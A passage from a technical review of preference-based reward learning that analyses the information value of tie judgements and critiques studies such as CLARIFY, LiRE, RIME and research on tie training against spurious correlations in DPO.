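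The formula gives an upper limit, because p should be the learner's forecast for each pair rather than the average over a dataset. Suppose half the pairs show two fallen robots and the learner knows that the teacher will call them equal, so it learns nothing from those answers. If the other half always have a winner, the average is half a bit per answer, not the 1.50 that the table gives for a 50% share. A preference also provides less than one bit when the learner can predict it. For example, if the learner is 90% sure which segment will win, the direction provides 0.47 bits. Later answers may also repeat information from earlier ones.

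Mistakes reduce the information in a forced choice. *Residual Reward Models* uses teachers that reverse 10% or 15% of their labels, which leaves 0.53 or 0.39 bits per forced choice. Without mistakes, allowing ties gives more information than forcing a choice until ties make up 77% of judgements. That threshold rises to about 90% if the teacher makes 10% mistakes on its single preferences but none on its ties, as a B-Pref teacher can.

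The calculation also does not measure how useful a bit is to the agent. Learning that two kinds of fall are equally bad matters only if the agent might otherwise have pursued one of them. The training loss may also miss some of the information in an answer. For example, a label of one half treats "within the threshold" as "exactly equal".

### Do tasks with more ties gain more?

Across their ten tasks, Liu and colleagues report a significant positive correlation between the share of ties and the percentage gain from their tie loss. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree. They conclude that ties contribute substantially to the improvement.

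Percentage gains are a poor measure here because they depend heavily on the baseline. A rank correlation ignores the size of the percentages, but it still places Hopper_hop near the top, even though that task gained the fewest points of the ten.

In the published scores, averaged over the four algorithms, a task's score without the tie loss (its baseline) has a rank correlation of −0.84 with its percentage gain and −0.07 with its gain in points. Some negative correlation with percentage gain is bound to appear because the gain is divided by the baseline. Any property that goes with low baselines, including a high share of ties, will therefore tend to correlate with percentage gains.

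The other end of the scale has a similar problem, because scores on task 10, where the teacher called only 4.65% of pairs equal, were already too close to the maximum to rise much. Task 9, with 10.96% ties, is more informative, and its score rose by about 17%, or 86 points. Point_mass_easy, with over 95% ties, gained most in both percentage and points, so the correlation is not purely an artefact. But ten tasks are a small sample, and running four algorithms on each does not give forty independent results.

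### What else determines the share

Sparse rewards, which an agent earns only on reaching a goal or getting close to it, can both raise the share of ties and lower the baseline. Two clips that miss the goal earn nothing and so tie exactly, and an agent that rarely receives a reward has trouble learning by any method. A correlation across tasks therefore can't separate the effect of ties from the effect of success being hard to find. Lee and colleagues left sparse rewards out of B-Pref because such rewards add a separate problem of exploration.

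The share of equal judgements also depends on the agent's behaviour. Liu and colleagues report that on Hopper_hop, fewer than 27% of judgements were single preferences with PEBBLE and fewer than 5% with SeqRank. The task and the teacher's threshold setting were the same, but the agents had learned different behaviour and so supplied different pairs.

Better performance may also cause more ties, rather than result from them, because the threshold for a tie rises with the agent's average return. *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a similar moving threshold, 0.5% of the average true return over recent training. If that means the return of a whole episode, the threshold is the same as B-Pref's at α = 0.1 for 50-step segments and 1,000-step episodes, even though the reported settings differ by a factor of twenty.

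Under B-Pref's rule as printed, the teacher also never answers "equal" when the agent has earned no reward. The threshold δ is then zero, and the teacher answers "equal" only if the clips' rewards differ by less than δ. Two clips with no reward differ by zero, which is not less than zero, so the teacher picks a winner. On a sparse-reward task, the recorded share of ties can therefore understate how many early pairs were truly equal.

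How the learner picks and combines pairs also matters. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) introduced LiRE, which sorts segments into a ranked list. It places each new segment by binary search, comparing it with a segment near the middle of the list, moving up or down according to the answer, and repeating. If the two segments tie, the new one joins the other's group and the search ends. The learner then trains on every pair in the list, with half labels for pairs in the same group.

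If ten segments fall into two groups of five, LiRE needs 13 judgements to sort them, and 8 of these (62%) are ties. The finished list yields 45 training pairs, of which 20 (44%) are ties. The share of ties therefore differs between the teacher's answers and the training set, and each tie the teacher reports supplies, on average, more than one label of 0.5.

This depends on the assumption that ties are transitive, which Luce's sugar example contradicts. If a new segment only has to tie with one member of a group to join it, the group can grow to include segments that the teacher could easily tell apart. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that transitivity may fail in practice, but report that LiRE still performed well in tests with noisy feedback and with people.

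### Raising the threshold on one task

Liu and colleagues also tested this within a single task, Pendulum_swingup, by raising the teacher's threshold α, which makes it answer "equal" more often. Their method's advantage over the baseline grew as α rose, and they take this as a sign that the method generalises beyond α = 0.1.

Holding the task fixed removes the largest confound in the comparison across tasks, but a growing advantage still doesn't show that ambiguity helps, because the advantage can grow while both learners get worse. If the baseline fell from 700 to 300 and the method with ties fell from 750 to 500, the advantage would rise from 50 points to 200. The information calculation predicts this pattern for a baseline that discards ties, which trains on 360 of 400 judgements when 10% are ties and on 40 when 90% are. If the baseline instead pools half labels with preferences, more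 ties dilute the remaining preferences. In both cases, the result supports using ties when the teacher gives many, but not encouraging the teacher to give more.

Raising α also makes the ties include pairs with larger differences, so treating them as equal introduces larger errors. The remaining preferences come from pairs that differ more. A sweep over α therefore changes the quality of both kinds of answer along with the share of ties.

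### Asking fewer ambiguous questions

The opposite strategy is to avoid pairs that the teacher can't separate. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method of the same name for doing this in offline learning, where the agent trains on a fixed collection of recorded behaviour. The simulated teacher skips a pair when the two segments' total rewards differ by less than a set fraction of the average segment's total reward. The paper calls this fraction the skip rate, but it is a threshold, not the share of pairs skipped. The values tested were 0.5 and 0.7, much higher than B-Pref's 0.1.

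The reward model never trains on the skipped pairs, but CLARIFY uses them to decide what to ask next. It works in three stages:

1. An encoder turns each segment into a list of 16 numbers, which gives it a position in an abstract space. One loss moves the two segments of a skipped pair closer together and the two segments of a judged pair further apart. Another takes two judged pairs at a time and moves the winners towards each other, the losers towards each other, and each winner away from the other pair's loser.
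2. For each distance between two segments, the method estimates from past answers how often the teacher could choose. It then samples new pairs mostly from distances at which clear answers outnumber skips.
3. Among the pairs that remain, it asks about those on which several reward models disagree most.

The loss on winners and losers is included because the loss on distances can overfit a small set of judgements and collapse ambiguous segments onto a single point. The winner-loser loss can also be trained on more examples, since n judged pairs can be combined in roughly n² ways.

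The second stage samples clear pairs more often. It averages two weights, each rescaled to total 1. The first is the share of clear answers minus the share of skips, or zero if that is negative. The second is the share of clear answers divided by the share of skips. At a distance where the teacher could choose 80% of the time, the weights are 0.6 and 4 before rescaling. At 20%, they are 0 and 0.25, so the method still occasionally samples such pairs.

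Mu and colleagues tested methods on nine tasks, with six runs per method. They used 1,000 judgements for each of seven robot-arm tasks, 500 for a running robot and 200 for a walking robot. The recorded behaviour came from a collection that Choi and colleagues built because agents trained on some popular datasets do well even with a wrong reward. CLARIFY had the highest average score on all nine tasks at the 0.5 threshold and on eight of nine at 0.7.

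The table gives results at 0.5 for the four tasks on which they also counted clear pairs. MR is an ordinary reward model, for which they describe no special way of choosing pairs. OPRL picks the pairs on which its reward models disagree most. Scores are success rates in per cent for the arm and returns for the walking robot.

| Task | Clear pairs (MR, OPRL, CLARIFY) | Score (MR, OPRL, CLARIFY) |
|---|---|---|
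| Turn a dial | 47%, 32%, 76% | 14, 57, 78 |
| Hammer a nail | 50%, 13%, 63% | 0.1, 15, 27 |
| Sweep into a target | 37%, 26%, 69% | 23, 61, 68 |
| Walk | 36%, 16%, 47% | 323, 646, 796 |

CLARIFY received the largest number of clear answers and scored best, but OPRL received the fewest and still beat MR on all nine tasks at both thresholds. On the hammer task, OPRL trained on about 130 preferences and MR on about 500. OPRL's preferences must have been more useful, presumably because they resolved disagreements among its reward models. Lee and colleagues saw the same pattern on Quadruped.

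When Mu and colleagues replaced their sampling with a rule that chose the pairs most likely to be clear, success fell from 78% to 61% on the dial task and from 68% to 49% on the sweeping task. They suggest that the chosen pairs were too similar. A pair can also be so clear that the learner can already predict the answer.

Most of CLARIFY's gain may come from the preferences rather than the skips. On the sweeping task, success was 40% with neither encoder loss, 53% with only the loss that uses skipped pairs, 62% with only the loss on winners and losers, and 68% with both. Adding the loss on skipped pairs to the loss on winners and losers raised success by about 6 points on both this task and the dial task.

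On the dial task, CLARIFY reached 59.5% with 100 judgements, while the baseline needed 2,000 to reach 59.0%, which suggests that good selection can replace many judgements. Mu and colleagues label this baseline MR, but it was probably OPRL, which would make the comparison more impressive. Its averages at 1,000 judgements on the two tasks (57.33 and 61.00) match OPRL's in their main results, where MR's are far lower (14.46 and 23.25).

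The lay summary of *CLARIFY* claims 20–40% less unclear feedback. The published ratios show a wider range, with the share of unclear pairs falling by 17–55% relative to MR and by 37–65% relative to OPRL.

In a small test with human answers on the walking task, labellers gave 100 answers per run, with three runs per method. They could state a preference for 63% of CLARIFY's pairs and 53% of OPRL's, a much smaller difference than with the simulated teacher. When they did state one, it agreed with the true reward 87% of the time for CLARIFY and 67% for OPRL. Per hundred questions, that is about 55 right and 8 wrong answers for CLARIFY, and 36 right and 18 wrong for OPRL. The resulting agents scored 421 with CLARIFY and 266 with OPRL. Clearer pairs seem to have helped mainly by preventing mistakes. The labellers were the paper's authors, who knew the tasks well.

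How far to avoid ambiguous questions depends on whether the learner trains on the answers. By the calculation, a learner that discards near-ties should get as few as possible, because each one wastes a question, while a learner that trains on them should get them on about one question in three. On the four tasks in the table, between 24% and 53% of CLARIFY's pairs were unclear, so answers that included ties could have carried about 1.5 bits each. Mu and colleagues did not test their selection method with half labels on the skipped pairs. They note that LiRE normally trains on such pairs but that their own setting excludes them from reward learning. If they applied this exclusion to LiRE as well, the comparison left out information that LiRE normally uses.

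### Separating the share from the task

To isolate the effect of the share of equal judgements, an experiment should use a fixed pool of recorded segments and a fixed threshold δ, so that neither changes as the agent improves. The experimenter can then set the share by choosing which pairs to train on, with each segment appearing about equally often at every share.

Two series of training sets would test the effects of adding ties to preferences and of replacing preferences with ties. The first keeps 100 single preferences and adds 0, 50, 100, 300 or 900 ties, which gives shares of 0%, 33%, 50%, 75% and 90%. If the agents improve as ties are added, the ties contribute something beyond the preferences. The second keeps the total at 400 judgements and replaces preferences with ties to give the same shares. The calculation predicts a peak near one third. A peak at a lower share would mean that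 losing a preference harms learning more than its one bit suggests.

The three kinds of learner proposed earlier should be trained on each set. One discards ties, one pools them with the other judgements as half labels, and one averages the losses for ties and strict preferences separately. A useful control is to add pairs in which the same segment appears twice. Any reward model gives both copies the same reward, so these pairs contain no information about the reward, and any change they cause in the pooled learner's score is due only to dilution of the other judgements.

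The experimenter should repeat these experiments on several tasks with dense and sparse rewards, and report scores in points alongside those of an agent trained on the true reward. If the best share of equal judgements is similar on every task, the share itself matters. If it changes with the sparsity of the reward, a correlation across tasks reflects differences between the tasks more than the effect of equal judgements. A separate series could keep the pairs fixed and vary only δ, to measure how much harm comes from calling larger differences equal.

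## Should an unsure teacher be made to choose?

Choosing clearer pairs, as CLARIFY does, reduces the number of hard questions but doesn't eliminate them. When a teacher can barely tell two clips apart, the interface can either offer an "about equal" button or require the teacher to pick a winner. Requiring a winner produces a preference every time, but many of those preferences are wrong on close pairs. How much harm the mistakes do depends largely on whether they are random.

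### What a forced choice tells the learner

If the true reward gap between two clips is 0.1, a teacher who follows the Bradley–Terry model picks the better clip 52.5% of the time. For a learner with no idea beforehand which clip is better, one answer gives 1 − H(0.525), or about 0.002 bits, of information about which it is. An answer gives 0.16 bits at a gap of 1 and 0.72 bits at a gap of 3. At a gap of 0.1, the learner would need about 1,100 answers for the majority to be right 95% of the time.

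It rarely matters which of two nearly equal clips is better, as long as the reward model learns a small gap between them. If the teacher guesses at random, the guesses average out to a tie, as randomly assigned winners do, but only over many answers. If the true gap is 0.1, the fitted gap still has a standard error of about 0.45 after 20 answers, whereas a single tie would set the target at zero, only 0.1 from the true value.

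Mistakes that lean one way don't average out. In the earlier example, a teacher who picked the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time created a false gap of 0.41. With 100 answers, that gap is only about two standard errors from zero. With 10,000 it is about 20, so more data makes the false gap look more certain. The error also spreads to pairs that aren't close. If a linear reward model learns a bonus of 0.41 for every extra 100 words, an answer with 500 extra words gets a bonus of about 2, enough to cancel an equal real gap in the other direction. A robot's teacher who leans towards showier movements would cause the same problem.

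An "about equal" button helps only if the teacher presses it. If this teacher pressed it on half the equal pairs and still leaned 60–40 on the rest, the false gap would fall to 0.20. A teacher who believes longer answers are better would never press it.

### The case for an "about equal" button

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, give the example of a robot that wants to know how fast to reach for a plate. If the right speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second, a question that splits the range in half might compare 4.9 with 5.1, which a person can't tell apart. Their model of the teacher includes a smallest noticeable difference and is the same as the Rao–Kupper model, with this difference in place of ln θ. They set it to 1, which is equivalent to θ = 2.7 and gives these probabilities:

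| True gap | Forced choice (better, worse) | With the button (better, equal, worse) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52%, 48% | 29%, 46%, 25% |
| 1 | 73%, 27% | 50%, 38%, 12% |
| 3 | 95%, 5% | 88%, 10%, 2% |

At a gap of 1, the button removes more than half of the wrong answers, but also almost a third of the right ones. Even if the learner discards every tie, the average answer still provides more information about which clip is better (0.18 bits) than a forced choice does (0.16 bits), because the remaining preferences are more reliable. If the teacher were too reluctant to choose, the average answer would provide less information than a forced choice. With a smallest noticeable difference of 3, it provides 0.06 bits.

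Bıyık and colleagues tested the button on four simulated tasks: controlling a simple linear system, driving a car, tossing an object into a basket, and reaching past obstacles with a robot arm. For each task they created 100 simulated users with random feature weights and measured how closely the direction of the learned weights matched that of the true weights. Users with the button gave fewer wrong answers, and the learner found their weights faster.

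They then tested whether the ties themselves helped by comparing a learner that used the "about equal" answers with one that discarded them. Using them improved learning on driving, tossing and reaching, and made little difference on the linear system. Liu and colleagues' robot experiments had left this comparison unclear, although here the reward was linear and the learner had the right model of the teacher. In another test, each user had a different smallest noticeable difference, ranging from 0 to 2, which the learner had to infer. The "about equal" button still worked better than forced choice.

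The user study in the same paper is about which questions to ask. A popular method, volume removal, picks the pair whose answer should rule out the most candidate weights. Bıyık and colleagues prove that two identical clips are an optimal choice under this rule, because each answer is equally likely. They instead maximise the expected information:

information = (learner's uncertainty about the answer) − (teacher's own uncertainty when answering)

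For two identical clips and a forced choice, this is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. For a pair where half of the candidate weights strongly favour one clip and half strongly favour the other, it is close to 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The rule therefore favours questions that the learner can't predict but the teacher can answer easily. The learner can also use it to stop when no remaining question is informative enough to justify asking.

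Fifteen people answered questions about the driving and tossing tasks, and twelve about a real robot arm. Each answered 30 questions per task, half chosen by each method. They found the information-based questions easier on all three tasks and preferred the resulting behaviour on the two tasks where they compared it. Every question required a choice, so the study supports asking clearer questions but provides no evidence about how people use the button.

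### The case for hard choices

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, argue that difficult decisions can reveal more about preferences than easy ones. They study an observer watching someone who must make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts, such as a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let q be the probability that the patient is having one, c the loss from treating someone who isn't, and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat someone who is. The expected loss is (1 − q)c from treating and q(1 − c) from not treating, so treating has the lower expected loss whenever q is greater than c.

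We can infer c from the probability of a heart attack at which the doctor starts treating. A doctor who starts at 20% considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as a needless treatment. If the doctor always knew the diagnosis, every value of c would lead to the same decisions, so we could not infer c from any amount of data.

Laidlaw and Russell prove that estimating c to within ε takes on the order of 1/(p_c · ε) decisions, where p_c measures how densely the cases fall around the switching point. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p_c = 1, and estimating c to within 0.01 takes on the order of 100 decisions. If cases near the switching point are a tenth as common, it takes on the order of 1,000.

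This result is a reason to ask about difficult trade-offs, but not to remove the tie button. The doctor is unsure about the patient but quite sure how to weigh the two mistakes, whereas a teacher comparing two similar clips may be unsure which is better, and then the answer is nearly random. The proof also assumes that the doctor applies the rule exactly, even when q is just above c. Laidlaw and Russell extend it to people who ignore some of the evidence but still choose the best rule available to them. At the switching point, the two options have equal expected cost, so a doctor who could answer "equal" there would reveal c immediately.

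Mistakes can also be informative if the learner knows how the teacher makes them. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and measured how well a learner could infer their reward from their behaviour. One test used a driving task with four possible rewards, so the learner needed 2 bits to identify the reward. A driver who planned three steps ahead revealed 1.0 bit, one who planned five steps revealed 0.81, and one who planned seven revealed almost nothing. The driver who planned furthest ahead merged between two cars under every reward. The short-sighted drivers made the mistake of leaving the road to overtake when the reward for speed was high enough, which helped the learner infer their reward.

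These gains depend on the learner having the right model of the bias. When the learner treated systematically biased people as if their errors were random, its estimates could be worse than its initial guess. Knowing the type of bias but not its strength was often enough to avoid most of this loss of accuracy. These experiments used demonstrations, so they are only indirect evidence about comparisons. The closest parallel is the earlier result of Skalse and colleagues that the size of a gap can be inferred from error rates if the noise follows a known formula.

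If the noise level is uncertain, it is safer to assume that the teacher is less reliable. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found this in simulations with both comparisons and demonstrations. Suppose the teacher picks a clip whose true reward is lower by 1. With a rationality constant of 1, the true reward gives this answer a probability of 27%. With a constant of 5, which assumes a more reliable teacher, the probability is 0.7%, so a single mistake becomes strong evidence against the true reward. They estimated the constant by first asking the teacher to judge by four known rewards, with five answers for each.

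Teachers should see hard trade-offs, such as a choice between a fast gait that sometimes ends in a fall and a slow one that never does, and should still be able to call the two options equal. Forcing a choice makes sense when the learner has a tested model of teachers' mistakes, or when teachers press "equal" to avoid thinking.

### Filtering suspect labels

Teachers will still give some wrong preferences even with a tie button. Cheng and colleagues designed RIME to detect these by comparing each label with the reward model's prediction. It relies on the finding that neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise wrong labels, so a label with a high loss is suspect, at least early in training.

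For a single preference, the filter's score is −ln P, where P is the probability that the reward model gives to the teacher's answer. RIME then applies two thresholds:

1. If the labels it trusts have a loss of at most ρ, a wrong label should score at least about −ln ρ + ρ/2. With ρ = 0.1 this is 2.35, or a predicted probability of 9.5%. RIME adds a tolerance of three standard deviations of the scores, which shrinks to one during training, and sets aside labels above the total.
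2. If the score is above 6.9, which means a predicted probability below one in a thousand, RIME reverses the label and trains on it.

The filter needs a reasonable reward model from the start, so RIME first trains the model to predict the exploration bonus that the agent receives before any judgements arrive. On Walker with 30% wrong labels, the full method scored 741. It scored 457 without this initial training and 492 without the lower threshold.

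The table compares RIME with PEBBLE, the algorithm it modifies. The scores with a teacher who makes mistakes are averages over five error rates up to 30%, with ten runs each. The scores with the Equal teacher come from five runs.

| Task | Mistakes: PEBBLE | Mistakes: RIME | Equal: PEBBLE | Equal: RIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (return) | 692 | 838 | 931 | 955 |
| Quadruped (return) | 209 | 416 | 743 | 784 |
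| Button Press (success) | 50% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Hammer (success) | 26% | 42% | 53% | 54% |

RIME helped a lot with wrong labels on these tasks, except on Cheetah, where it made almost no difference (602 against 605). The two algorithms performed similarly with the Equal teacher, as expected, because that teacher makes no mistakes. Softening every label did not help the way filtering did. With 30% wrong labels, PEBBLE scored 425 on Walker with softening and 431 without it.

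Cheng and colleagues also collected 100 judgements from five students with no background in robotics to teach a simulated robot backflips. Nearly 40% of the answers disagreed with a reward written by experts, yet the agent trained with RIME learned consecutive backflips. If those errors had been random, each answer would have provided about 0.03 bits, or about 3 bits in total, which seems too little for the task. The disagreements probably fell mainly on close pairs, or reflected a different idea of a good backflip.

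### Errors that depend on what the teacher sees

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* tests RIME on errors that are concentrated in certain kinds of pair. One simulated teacher errs more often when two clips have similar states and actions. Another reverses the labels on the pairs with the smallest learned reward gaps. These are RIME's average returns over five runs with 30% wrong labels:

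| Task | Random errors | Errors on similar clips | Errors on the smallest learned gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 363 | 517 | 498 |
| Cheetah | 473 | 381 | 182 |
| Quadruped | 313 | 214 | 195 |
| Hammer | 2,391 | 851 | 860 |
| Button Press | 2,782 | 1,306 | 865 |
| Sweep Into | 1,718 | 197 | 1,618 |

Errors on close pairs did more harm than random errors on five of the six tasks, although they should do little harm. Walker was the exception. On Cheetah and Button Press, the difference in the last column is over four standard errors. The design of that teacher explains part of this. It is wrong on every pair it selects, while a person who can't choose is wrong about half the time. It also selects pairs by the gap between the reward model's scores, and a poor reward model can give similar scores to clips that a person could easily tell apart.

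The paper reports that algorithms with no filter often outperform RIME. Its evidence is that RIME was not the best of four algorithms in 94% of cases on Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. But even if all four were equally good, each would miss first place 75% of the time on average. RIME has a higher average than PEBBLE in 54 of 84 settings with concentrated errors on these three tasks, and in 39 of 48 on the robot-arm tasks. The exception is Cheetah, where PEBBLE has the higher average in 18 of 28 settings, including all four with errors on the smallest learned gaps.

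Errors on similar clips seem less harmful in a test that used an AI model as the teacher. A small vision-language model compared images of a pole balanced on a cart and was wrong 46% of the time, mostly when the two images looked alike. The agent trained on its judgements still reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of errors was spread at random. The prompt allowed the model to answer that it was unsure or saw no difference, and the learner discarded those pairs. Evidently, a teacher can have this option and still guess wrong on nearly half of the pairs it judges.

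In Walker, when the teacher's errors fell on similar clips, a learner that discarded the most similar pairs, up to the known share of errors, did better than ordinary RIME. This requires the learner to know what kind of mistake the teacher makes. An "about equal" button lets the teacher mark many of these pairs directly, but the paper excludes ties from training on the grounds that they add no signal for telling clips apart.

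### Can a filter mistake a close pair for an error?

If the reward model scores two clips equally, each possible preference has a probability of 50% and a filter score of 0.69. RIME then cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one and will usually keep either, so errors are hard to catch on pairs whose learned scores are closest.

The opposite mistake occurs when two clips are equally good but the reward model wrongly rates one much higher. Suppose it rates A 3 higher than B, and the teacher, forced to choose, picks each half the time. An answer of A scores 0.05 and an answer of B scores 3.05. With a threshold of 2.35, RIME keeps the answers that agree with the false gap and sets aside those that would correct it. If the false gap is above 6.9, RIME turns the answers for B into votes for A. In both cases, the teacher's guesses no longer average out to a tie.

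A tie is much less likely to be lost this way. Its score under the same formula is ln cosh(Δ/2), which is 0.86 at a gap of 3, so it passes the filter and pulls the gap towards zero. A tie's score reaches 2.35 only at a gap of about 6.1, while a contradicting preference reaches that score at a gap of 2.25. Reversing a tie's label also has no effect, because the label is one half.

Ties could still make the filter stricter for other labels. If ρ is literally the largest loss on any trusted label, one trusted tie, whose loss is at least 0.69, would lower the first threshold from 2.35 to about 0.7 before the tolerance is added. RIME might then set aside many correct preferences that the reward model had not yet learned. RIME scored well with the Equal teacher, which suggests that this did little harm there. But Cheng and colleagues tested ties and mistakes with separate teachers, so their results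 don't show how the filter performs when a teacher gives both.

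## Do equal judgements help a reward model generalise?

A reward model generalises if it still works when the teacher, the task, or the correlations between features of a behaviour change. The evidence on whether equal judgements help differs greatly between these three cases.

### Three meanings of generalisation

Liu and colleagues base their claim that their method generalises on the sweep of the teacher's threshold α described earlier. They trained a separate reward model for each value of α, using answers from a teacher with that value. The sweep therefore tests whether the training method still works when the teacher judges more pairs equal, but not how a trained reward model behaves in situations its training data did not cover.

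Liu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each of their ten tasks, so they didn't test whether a reward learned on one task works on another. For example, a reward learned from a robot on flat ground might be used to train a robot on stairs. Ties could make such a transfer harder. In the earlier two-feature example, a tie between a low jump and a high one removed height from the reward. That is right for a robot that only has to make progress, but a robot on a course with hurdles would need a reward that counts height.

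The third kind of change is a broken correlation. Suppose longer answers in a training set also tend to be more accurate. A reward model can then predict the teacher's choices from length, accuracy or both, and testing it on held-out pairs from the same source won't show which it uses. A model that relies on length will fail if it later has to score answers that are long only because they are padded. Chen and colleagues' test on unseen ties doesn't cover this case, because they built the training and test pairs by the same rule. The direct evidence comes from experiments published in 2026, nearly all by one group of researchers.

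### Why correct preferences can still reward the wrong feature

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya and colleagues divide the features of an answer into causal ones, which determine its true value, and spurious ones, which don't. Their analysis of DPO is easiest to follow with one feature of each kind. Let m_c and m_s be the average amounts by which the winner exceeds the loser on the causal and the spurious feature. Let V_c and V_s be the average squared differences, and C the average product of the two differences. While reward gaps are small, the logistic curve is nearly a straight line, and with unlimited data DPO settles on a spurious weight of

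w_s = (2/β) · (V_c · m_s − C · m_c) / (V_c · V_s − C²)

measured as a change from the reference model.

The term with m_s is the mean bias. If winners are longer than losers on average, DPO starts to reward length from its first step. The term with C is leakage. If length and accuracy rise and fall together, the fit splits weight between them, and this can happen even when winners are not longer on average. More data from the same source only makes the estimates of these averages more precise, so the learned weight moves closer to w_s rather than to zero.

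By the theorem, w_s is "generically" non-zero, meaning that it is non-zero unless the two terms cancel. They do cancel in one important case, when the model has the exact causal feature and the teacher follows the Bradley–Terry model using that feature alone. DPO is then a logistic regression of the correct form, and with unlimited data it recovers the teacher's weights, including a weight of zero for length. Correct preferences lead to a spurious weight when the model's information about the causal features is incomplete or noisy, or when its formula doesn't match how the teacher chooses.

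Noisy readings are probably the usual case. Suppose two answers differ in true quality by Q, and the teacher always picks the better one. The model has a reading of accuracy and a reading of length, and each differs between the answers by Q plus independent noise with the same variance as Q. Under the formula, the two readings get equal weight, because length does help predict which answer is better. If all the quantities are normally distributed, the model picks the better answer 80% of the time. If the correlation between length and quality then reverses, so that better answers are shorter, the two readings cancel and the model is right only 50% of the time, even though every training label was correct.

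The harm from the spurious weight depends on the change. Moya and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, DPO's objective changes by (β/2) · w_s times the change in m_s. If length keeps its old relation to quality, relying on it does no harm. They also split the loss in performance after a change into estimation error, which shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of training pairs, and error from the changed correlation, which remains however many pairs there are.

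### How ties shrink the spurious weight

Moya and colleagues propose tie training as a remedy. It adds pairs whose causal features are equal but whose spurious features differ, and picks each winner at random. These pairs add nothing to the mean bias, because the winner is random, or to C, because the causal features match. They only increase V_s, the spread of the spurious feature, which has the same effect on the fit as making length a noisier guide to quality.

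If p is the share of ties, and k is the variance of the spurious feature in ties relative to ordinary pairs, the new spurious weight is at most this fraction of the old one:

(1 − p) / ((1 − p) + pk)

With p = 0.25 and k = 5, the bound is 0.75/(0.75 + 1.25) = 0.375.

| Share of ties | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

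A few ties with a large spurious contrast can therefore shrink the weight more than many ties with a small one. For example, 10% ties at k = 20 shrink it more than 50% ties at k = 1.

In the example with noisy readings, both weights start at 0.33, ignoring a common factor. With 25% ties and k = 5, the weight on length falls to 0.10 and the weight on accuracy rises to 0.45, close to the 0.50 it would have without length as an input. The model's accuracy after the reversal rises from 50% to 70%. On pairs like those in training, it falls from 80% to 78%, because length was a useful clue there and the model now uses it less.

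Moya and colleagues found the same effect in simulations with five causal and five spurious features, where adding ties reduced the distance between the causal weights and those of a model trained without the spurious features by about 80%. Ties between options that differed in the causal features also worked, provided those differences were small relative to the spurious ones. Larger causal differences would shrink the causal weights as well as the spurious ones.

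The proof makes several assumptions:

- The features are fixed, and training changes only their weights.
- Reward gaps stay small enough for the straight-line approximation.
- The teacher's preferences would not change if only the spurious features did.
- Ties match exactly on the causal features and have balanced winners.
- A further regularity condition holds for the combined data.

The simple bound also requires the spurious features to vary equally and independently of one another, in both ordinary pairs and ties. With several spurious features, the theorem guarantees only that the damage from a change in correlations stays within the worst case for a model trained without ties, so ties could still make a particular change more damaging. With a single spurious feature, ties never increase the damage.

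### Tests with reversed correlations

Large neural networks violate most of these assumptions, so experiments are needed to determine whether ties help them. Moya and colleagues first trained a small network to score items whose quality they knew. Its inputs were a scrambled mixture of noisy causal readings and spurious features, one of which correlated very closely with quality. They then tested the network on pairs in which the spurious features' relationship to quality was reversed.

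Without ties, the network picked the better item only about 25% of the time, well below chance, so it was mostly following the shortcut. Accuracy stayed at that level as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs, as the theory predicts. When a quarter of the pairs were ties, accuracy rose to about 70%, but only with training sets of about 32,000 pairs or more. In smaller sets, estimation error hid most of the benefit. The network is a reward model trained on comparisons, so this test is the closest of these to the robot experiments, though it involved no robot.

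The ties in this test were very well targeted at the spurious features. Moya and colleagues describe them in the text as pairs of nearly equal quality, but their list of settings describes pairs with identical causal readings and exactly opposite spurious ones. In either case, they knew which features were spurious when they built the ties.

Their language-model test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about a billion parameters, which had to choose the better of two invented hotels. A hotel's true value depended on its price, distance, star rating and amenities. Seven other details, such as street number, lobby size and number of employees, did not affect it, but in the training set better hotels also had better values for all seven. The model could therefore judge hotels by these irrelevant details instead of the four that mattered.

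Moya and colleagues trained one model on single preferences alone and two others on the same preferences plus either informative or uninformative ties. Informative ties paired hotels of nearly equal value, one with the best possible spurious details and the other with the worst. Uninformative ties also paired hotels of nearly equal value, but their spurious details varied with value as they did in the training set, so the two hotels looked much alike.

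| Training data | Same correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single preferences only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With uninformative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Informative ties raised accuracy after the reversal by 23 points without lowering it on familiar pairs. The model trained on these ties did better with the correlation reversed than with it removed, which a small remaining reliance on the spurious details would explain. If those details always favour the wrong hotel but have little weight, they shrink every reward gap without changing its sign. If they vary at random, they can outweigh the difference between two hotels of similar value. Removing the correlation is therefore the harder test for such a small reliance, and on that test informative ties beat uninformative ones by only about one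 point.

It is unclear what share of the language model's training pairs were ties. The paper gives a mixing value of 0.3, which means 70% were ties under the paper's definition, but the researchers have also described the training set as 30% ties.

### Did extra data cause the improvement?

The language models trained on ties were also trained on all the single preferences used for the ordinary model. Any improvement might therefore come from having more training pairs rather than from the ties in particular.

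The researchers reply that more single preferences did not help the small network, whose accuracy after the reversal stayed flat as its data grew 64-fold. They also point out that informative ties led to 87% accuracy and uninformative ties to 77%, although both added the same amount of data.

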